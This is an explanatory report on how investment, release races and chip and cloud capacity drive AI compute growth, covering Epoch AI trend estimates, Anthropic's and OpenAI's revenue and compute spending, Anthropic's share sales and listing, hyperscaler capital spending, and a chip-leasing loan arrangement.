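# How investment, release races and chip and cloud capacity speed up AI development

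## How money becomes computing power, and computing power becomes better AI

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on money and physical equipment as well as research ideas. The equipment supplies compute, the industry's term for the computing power of specialized chips, together with the data centers that hold them and the electricity they use. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have needed far more compute with each generation of models. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute behind the leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

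In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic said that developing its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies spend money on chips and data centers, which supply compute, and the labs divide that compute among training new models, running experiments and serving users. Each step takes time and can fail independently of the others.

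### What the money buys

The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw. A one-gigawatt center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers, the machines that contain the chips, make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Construction takes about two years, so the center's funders pay long before anyone trains a model there.

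Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that led a surge in sales in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

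OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind and 1.2 million at Anthropic. The DeepMind estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google splits its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. For a lab that rents, turning money into computing power depends on another company's willingness to build capacity years ahead, expecting the lab to pay for it.

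### Training, experiments and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. Experiments are trial runs that researchers use to decide what to put into the next model. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users, and it brings in the revenue. A chip being used for inference is not available for experiments, so every lab has to decide how much current income to give up for a better model later.

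The labs have struck that balance differently. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development (R&D), which covers both training and experiments. In 2024, R&D had the larger share. Anthropic leans further towards R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third of it went to serving customers. Labs rarely publish this split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes it as one of three measurements that would let the public follow what happens inside the labs.

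Labs use most of their R&D compute for work other than training the models that reach the public, which is the main reason a research idea alone does not produce a frontier model. Researchers first test an idea on a small model. Some ideas that help a small model do little for a large one, so the lab repeats the test on larger models, and each step up costs more. The lab also generates synthetic data, which is training material written by AI models, and trains models that it never releases. It does all this before committing to the final training run.

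*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went into finding out how to make them. The paper also found that final runs took a minority of spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

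These shares are very uncertain. Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of each final run from its estimated number of operations and from assumptions about the rental price and how busy the chips were. They also measured spending rather than computation. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, only a very large error would raise the final runs' share from 10% to a majority.

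Companies behind the frontier can spend less on experiments by copying the leaders. They can read the leaders' publications, train on the output of their models, or learn that something is possible and stop trying the alternatives. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose, and final training does take up a larger share of spending at MiniMax than at Z.ai or OpenAI. But Z.ai, which should benefit from copying in the same way, has a share close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu regard three cases as too few to settle the matter. Companies at the frontier have no one ahead of them to copy, and even a successful copier still has to pay for its own final training run and for the inference that follows.

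According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers now also improve results during inference by letting a model use more compute before it answers, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The same amount of hardware can also handle more inference than it used to. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Chip sales therefore understate how fast the supply of usable AI has grown.

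### Three forces on the chain

Investor capital lets labs buy compute before they have earned the money for it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that build-out, much of it in place before Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly in 2026. Money on this scale gives chipmakers and cloud companies the orders they need to expand. It also puts pressure on other labs, which must expect a stronger model from a rival that has just financed a larger data center.

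In a release race, companies respond to one another's models and features by releasing their own. A lab can't rely on an old model for revenue for long, because prices fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A strong release can quickly bring in customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, during a surge in demand for coding models and agents. Results like that attract more capital, and the added usage fills data centers.

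Chip and cloud capacity determines how much compute the money can buy, and when. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the large cloud companies expected in April 2026 to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, but they were still not buying enough compute to meet demand. Because compute is scarce, labs compete for chips as well as customers. They reserve capacity earlier and in larger blocks, so they return to investors sooner. Scarcity also leads rivals to make deals with each other. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, shareholders, customers and rivals of Anthropic, and the prospectus warns that they could put their own compute needs first.

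### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI publishes growth rates for three points along the chain.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to double | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Compute of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

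Chip sales grew at a rate of roughly 6 times a year in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You treats the much slower growth since 2024 as a separate trend.

The top two rows of the table are consistent because chip sales measure what the whole world adds in a quarter, whereas training compute measures what one lab puts into one model. Labs cannot train on chips that nobody has made, but a training run draws on the entire stock of working chips, old and new, and training runs can grow faster than that stock for several reasons.

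The leading labs have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. The labs' budgets show the same shift. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and that Anthropic's rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Labs have also used more chips in parallel for each training run and made the runs longer. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips uses twice the compute, but chip sales figures don't reflect this.

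As a rough example, if the world's stock of compute triples in a year and a lab's share of it rises by a third, the lab has four times as much compute as before. If the lab also makes its largest training run a quarter longer, that run uses five times as much. The actual mix differs from lab to lab, and the fivefold trend is less certain for recent models because labs have disclosed little about their training since early 2025. A lab's share of the world's chips can't keep rising forever, so growth from a rising share is temporary.

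For the world as a whole there is no share to gain, and the growth of new compute comes down to an identity:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

The compute that buyers get in a year equals the dollars they spend multiplied by price-performance, the amount of computation each dollar of chips buys. The yearly growth factors therefore multiply too. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending, the money they put into long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, by about 70% a year, while price-performance has been improving by 49% a year. At those rates, the compute they buy grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5, each year, which matches the trend in chip sales.

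The match is good, but partly by luck. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by 36% to 66% a year, which would put the product between 2.3 and 2.8. Its 49% figure is adjusted for inflation, while companies report their spending in unadjusted dollars. Using the unadjusted figure of 45% gives a product just under 2.5. Capital spending also covers land, power contracts and maintenance, so it is a good proxy for chip purchases only while chips make up a steady share of it.

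Growth is less regular in single years than the trend, with most of it coming from higher spending in 2024 and the larger part from better chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of chip purchases add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. In 2024, spending roughly tripled and price-performance rose by 23%, so buyers obtained about 3.8 times as much new compute as the year before. In 2025, spending rose by 63% and price-performance rose by 91% as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips were taking over the market, so buyers obtained about 3.1 times as much new compute as in 2024.

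The same identity, applied to a single model, explains why training costs have grown more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in compute per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in compute.

How much computing power a dollar buys also depends on who spends it. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay roughly the cost of manufacturing them, while most other buyers also pay Nvidia's margin. At the end of 2025, a dollar Google spent on its TPU v6e chip bought about two and a half times the specified performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. An outside customer would not get Google's price, and performance on real work can differ considerably from the specifications.

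More spending does not necessarily buy proportionately more compute. If chip prices rise by 25% and the chips get no faster, each dollar buys a fifth less compute, and 70% more spending yields only 36% more new compute. There are signs of rising costs in 2026, including higher memory prices and an increase of about 30% in the hourly cost of renting a chip. At that rental price, a lab with an unchanged budget gets about 23% less compute. Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025 and uses a single price for most chips throughout, so it does not reflect these increases.

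## Revenue and share sales: how AI labs pay for compute before they earn it

A lab has to order most of its compute a year or two before it knows how much its customers will want. Cloud companies need that long to build data centers, and they expect the lab to sign a long contract before they start. The lab therefore has to base its spending commitments on a revenue forecast, and AI revenue has been very hard to forecast. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could grow 80-fold that year, according to a New York Times headline quoted in Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. By the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was running at about seven and a half times its level at the start of the year.

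### Buying too much or too little

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has said that a lab can't serve its customers if it underestimates how much compute it will need, and can go bankrupt paying for idle chips if it overestimates. He plans for several scenarios within what he calls a "cone of uncertainty", according to a Machine Heart article on how AI companies decide how much compute to buy.

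A lab has little room for error when it contracts for compute based on forecast revenue. For example, a hypothetical lab with $10 billion in revenue expects it to grow fivefold over the next year and contracts for $30 billion of compute. If the forecast is right, revenue reaches $50 billion and compute costs 60% of it. If revenue only triples, which would be exceptional in almost any other industry, compute costs 100% of it and leaves nothing for salaries or other expenses.

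The lab could instead plan for sales to triple to $30 billion and contract for only $18 billion of compute. The table compares the two choices, assuming each dollar of sales requires 60 cents of compute.

| Compute contracted | Customers want $20 billion of service | Customers want $30 billion | Customers want $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Compute takes 150% of revenue | 100% | 60% |
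| $18 billion | 90% | 60% | 60%, but the lab turns away $20 billion of sales |

The smaller contract is much safer if demand is lower than expected, but if demand is strong, the lab loses $20 billion of business to rivals, who can spend the money on their next models.

Anthropic spent much of 2026 short of compute. Its annualized revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, to a reported $65 billion a year later. By April 2026 its users faced stricter limits and more outages, and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the downtime was pushing some business customers to competitors. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said a lab in that position can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere.

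Anthropic did buy capacity elsewhere, from xAI, in a deal signed in May with xAI's owner, SpaceX. The deal runs through May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic can therefore leave if demand falls, and SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models in one of the same data centers, can take the capacity back.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of capacity that the company bought at short notice. That would be about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic could not have earned as much without the extra capacity, so not all of the $5 billion can be counted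 as the cost of a bad forecast.

### From usage to revenue to the next model

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better AI. OpenAI went through this loop first. It reportedly earned $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then attracted so many users that its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, and that growth helped it raise money for a much larger supply of chips. Anthropic followed with coding agents. Around the time it released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025, these agents became useful enough to change how programmers worked, and Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the following quarter.

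By August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue had grown from $30 billion at the start of the year to about $105 billion. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue while OpenAI records only its share, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks.

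Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue. It took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, according to Park, who cites documents seen by Bloomberg. That is a yearly rate of about $27 billion, so OpenAI's revenue must have grown very quickly over the summer if the August figure of more than $40 billion counts the same things.

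Compute spending has grown along with revenue at both labs. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year, about as fast as its revenue grew in the year to August.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 that had risen to $2.08, because usage grew faster than the compute bill.

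| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about $3.1 billion | almost 150% |
| First, 2026 | $4.8 billion | about $3.3 billion | about 70% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | almost 60% |

The compute figures in the first two rows are approximate because they come from subtracting one published total from another or dividing revenue by the published ratio. In the third quarter, compute's share of revenue was close to the 60% in the invented example, where the forecast had come true. Anthropic still lost money on its operations that quarter because its other costs exceeded the remaining 40%. To make a profit, a lab needs compute to take well under 60% of revenue, or its other costs to grow more slowly than its sales.

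Revenue has paid for serving customers more easily than for research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on the compute that served its customers. The remaining $1.8 billion would have covered less than half of the $4.1 billion spent on research compute, even before salaries. Investors covered the rest. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus later put spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, slightly above the $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's estimate, and the operating loss at $8.06 billion.

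If Anthropic's employees stopped using its models, Rao said, "we could serve billions of dollars more revenue with that internal compute", according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic gives up that revenue because its staff use the models to build the next ones. Claude Code, its coding agent, writes more than 90% of the company's code. This choice would be much harder for a lab that depended entirely on current revenue, because every chip it moved into research would reduce the income that pays for chips.

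### What share sales add

Anthropic has raised much more money with each sale of shares, and its share price has risen even faster than the amounts raised. GIC (2026), the Singaporean investment fund, took part in a $13 billion round in 2025, then led a $30 billion round with the investment firm Coatue in February 2026. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May, which Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* compares with annualized revenue of $47 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November in the largest share offering on record, surpassing SpaceX's.

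| Sale | Raised by Anthropic | Value of the company | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, private round | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026, private round | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026, private round | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026, stock market listing | $79.4 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 5.3% |

The $183 billion valuation comes from Fortune (2026), and the percentages are the money raised divided by the company's value. Anthropic sold a smaller share of itself in November than in 2025 and raised six times as much money. This is the main reason fast revenue growth speeds up compute buying more than the revenue alone could. Investors pay now for income they expect many years from now, and the lab can spend their money on capacity immediately.

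Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. The final prospectus increased this to 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, so Anthropic received $79.4 billion before fees. The shares opened at $111.50, giving the company a market value of about $2 trillion.

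Anthropic did not need the money to pay its current bills. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. Operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. Almost all of its official $80 billion loss for those six months was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into shares, and it had to record a loss as those shares rose in value.

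The money is for compute that Anthropic has ordered but not yet received. The final prospectus lists $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and about $900.9 billion of committed spending on computing power and infrastructure, 27 times as much. The commitments run to 2045, and about half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year.

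Anthropic has committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue over those months would be $68 billion, slightly less than it owes. If revenue averaged twice that rate, the payments would take 52% of it. Anthropic has in effect bet on another year of very rapid growth, although growth at a fraction of the 2026 pace would keep the payments below revenue.

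Cash from share sales helps a lab survive disappointing revenue because shareholders, unlike lenders and landlords, can't demand payment. Adding the proceeds of the listing to Tully's cash figure gives about $201 billion. A private sale of shares to suppliers, which depended on the listing going through, would add $26 billion, bringing the total to $227 billion. That would cover slightly more than three years of payments at the first year's level, but only about half of what Anthropic owes by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from revenue, loans or further share sales.

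A large cash reserve also makes a lab's commitments more credible to cloud companies and lenders. A cloud company that builds for one customer takes a risk on that customer's survival, and so did the lenders who financed one large batch of Anthropic's chips against its future lease payments. Tully notes that Anthropic, which used to rent everything, has also begun to buy chips for some data centers that other companies operate. Buying requires far more money up front than renting, so a company with little cash could not do it.

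Some of Anthropic's suppliers also buy its shares. The May round included $15 billion from large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, and Anthropic named the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as partners in the round. The buyers in the November private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. These companies stand to gain or lose on both their shares in Anthropic and its orders, depending on whether it succeeds. Part of the demand for their products now comes from a customer they have helped to fund.

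### Investors who wanted less spending

In April 2026, Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares, while investors credited Anthropic with discipline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had encouraged the comparison. In December 2025 he told Fortune that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because revenue counts as income and a data center as a cost. The same month he complained at a conference that some AI companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks.

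OpenAI made the opposite case to investors, presenting its larger supply of compute as an advantage. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, agreed and predicted that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic did lose customers as a result, and it had to pay for short-term compute in the third quarter. But it also overtook OpenAI in revenue despite having less compute.

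The April report is weak evidence that investors penalize speed itself. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft of its own prospectus in late May and hoped to list in September at a value above $1 trillion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). It therefore still expected investors to fund its spending. In May, however, Anthropic's $65 billion funding round valued it above OpenAI for the first time, as The Next Web noted.

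Anthropic's record since then suggests that investors were judging revenue per dollar of compute rather than spending restraint. The draft prospectus that Dina described in September listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade. By November, Anthropic's committed spending was $900.9 billion, although that total covers more kinds of obligation. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company had warned investors that it might not stay profitable as its compute commitments came due. It then reported a loss, but investors still bought more shares than it had first planned to sell, at a higher price.

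### Customers who wanted smaller bills

The revenue in these forecasts comes largely from companies, and some of them have started to object to the cost. Labs usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent that works for hours uses many of them. Uber reportedly used up its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to genaipod's *The Money Machine*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have cut back because of usage costs.

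Other customers have kept buying but avoided the most expensive models. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, tracks AI spending at 70,000 companies. According to Ramp figures quoted by Willison (2026), the costly Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, and the older Opus 4.8 for 28.0%. Willison thinks Fable's price has limited its adoption. Its share of use must have been even lower than its share of spending, because each token costs more. A lab can't count on customers moving to its newest model just because it is the best.

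These complaints had not stopped corporate spending from growing overall. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year when it filed its prospectus, up from 950 in September 2025. Serving cost-conscious customers can also raise revenue. Rao said that after Anthropic cut a price, usage rose by more than enough to make up for it. But a lab that cuts prices needs more compute for each dollar it earns unless it has also made the model cheaper to run.

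Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Its revenue of $17.0 billion over those three months is a yearly rate of $68 billion, only slightly above the $65 billion reported for the end of July. Mowshowitz also noted the slowdown and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Customers may have been economizing, or Anthropic may have had too little capacity to sell them more. The difference matters because Anthropic has just ordered hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity, and new data centers would solve only the second problem.

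Anthropic's customers can also cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut its own. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two of them. Forrester advises companies to resist long commitments. By contrast, Tully counts $630 billion of contracts between Anthropic and its suppliers, 70% of which it can't cancel. Its agreement with Google sets a minimum spend, and Anthropic wrote in the draft that if it spends less, it "must pay Google the difference."

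## Borrowing, supplier guarantees and the spending of the large cloud companies

Anthropic's contracts commit it to pay for compute over many years, but someone has to buy the chips and put up the buildings before the first payment arrives. Five large cloud companies do most of this: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. For years they paid for it with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 their spending exceeded that cash, and they raised the difference from bond buyers, shareholders and private lenders.

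### Why the companies keep raising their spending

TrendForce, a market research firm, tracks those five cloud companies and four in China (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). In October 2026 it forecast that the nine companies' capital spending would reach $957 billion for the year, 106% more than in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). That implies about $465 billion for 2025. The five American companies accounted for nearly 90% of TrendForce's slightly lower August forecast, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

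Forecasters kept underestimating the increase. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion in capital spending in 2026 for eight of the nine companies, excluding ByteDance. By May 2026, the forecast for all nine was $830 billion. Wall Street analysts raised their estimate of the year's AI spending from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

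Some of the extra money buys no extra computing power. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise by only 32% in 2026. Spending is growing faster partly because new servers are much more powerful than old ones, but TrendForce also points to shortages that have raised component prices, especially for memory, and to suppliers who want payment in advance. Microsoft raised its planned spending to $190 billion in the spring, and higher component costs made up roughly $25 billion of that, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026).

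Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four biggest spenders put more than $210 billion into capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. All four now plan to spend more in 2026 than they planned in January, although the January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.

| Company | Spending in the third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
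|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The cloud companies say they could sell more compute than they have. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, telling analysts in October: "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Third-quarter sales figures support this, with revenue growing by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Microsoft also had $677 billion of signed contracts that it had not yet booked as revenue. However, part of the industry's demand comes from labs such as Anthropic, whose ability to pay depends on future growth.

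Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that the company could fund its spending plan. He conceded that spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient, but said the opportunity was arriving now.

Other executives have said outright that building too little is the greater danger. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly.

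The large cloud companies reason that a company with too much capacity can delay its next order until demand catches up, while a company with too little loses customers it may never win back. This reasoning holds better for buildings than for chips. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centers, which can last up to 40 years. A company can leave a surplus building empty for several years until it finds a tenant, but a surplus chip loses much of its value in that time because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

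Meta depends more on future products than the others do. AI has already improved its advertising, but Meta doesn't have a cloud business on the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's through which to rent out spare capacity. Its Muse AI is expensive to run, and Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Even so, it told investors in October that it would "continue investing aggressively" (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

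### Spending overtakes cash

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the five American companies' capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it makes any investments. It fitted trends to their quarterly filings since the release of GPT-4 in early 2023 and found that spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This was a simple extrapolation, and starting the cash flow trend earlier could move that date by a quarter in either direction.

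The companies' third-quarter results matched the prediction. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations generated a record $542.9 billion. The shortfall was $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. This was the first time spending had exceeded operating cash flow in records going back to 2011.

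The individual companies diverged from their trends more than the group did. The table shows free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, for the four companies that had just reported. The quarterly figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language review of the results.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend predicted it would turn negative |
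|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion | first quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

Meta reached this point a year early. Alphabet was at least half a year early, since its second quarter was negative too. Alphabet's third quarter looked worse because of one-off costs, including a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and a build-up of its own AI chips to sell. Without the fine, its free cash flow would still have been about −$3.9 billion. The companies could return to a combined surplus for a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash during the holiday season. But to meet its plan for the year, Alphabet alone would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, well above its third-quarter record.

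A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. It pays for a server when it buys it, but its accountants spread the cost over the server's useful life, so profits fall later and more slowly than cash. Epoch AI found that all five companies were still profitable and their profits were rising. Meta held more than $82 billion in cash and securities that it could sell.

The companies first funded their AI spending by cutting share buybacks. They spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. That freed $68.2 billion, nearly five times the $14 billion shortfall. Buybacks have now almost disappeared, so any further spending beyond what the companies' operations bring in has to come from cash reserves or outside funding.

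They have already begun raising that outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported that Alphabet had sold $85 billion of shares. Alphabet then raised about $41 billion more from shares and debt in the third quarter. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in late October, its first dollar bonds since 2017, even though its operations still covered its spending. Meta is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by the large cloud companies to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings.

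Other obligations don't yet show up in capital spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Texas and Louisiana, leaving about $33 billion to other investors. It will pay rent on the data centers from 2028 and 2029. Because outside investors pay most of the cost, arrangements like Meta's let companies build much faster than they could afford to alone.

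### The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

Lenders used the same principle to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Google designs these AI chips, and Broadcom helps produce them. Apollo, the investment firm that led the deal, called it the largest private financing ever, according to TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion*. Epoch AI has explained how the deal works.

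Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years from a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* reported that Apollo's Atlas SP Partners formed it. The vehicle borrows from investors, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, then uses Anthropic's payments to cover the interest and pay down the debt. The racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying. Because the vehicle does nothing else, lenders know exactly which payments and equipment back their loans.

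The lenders have committed $34.5 billion but pay it out in stages as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects about 16 payments over a little more than a year, averaging roughly $2.2 billion each, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. The debt so grows at about the same pace as the collateral. Anthropic can plan around the full amount from the start, and the vehicle doesn't pay interest on money it can't use yet.

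The debt comes in three classes with different levels of risk.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

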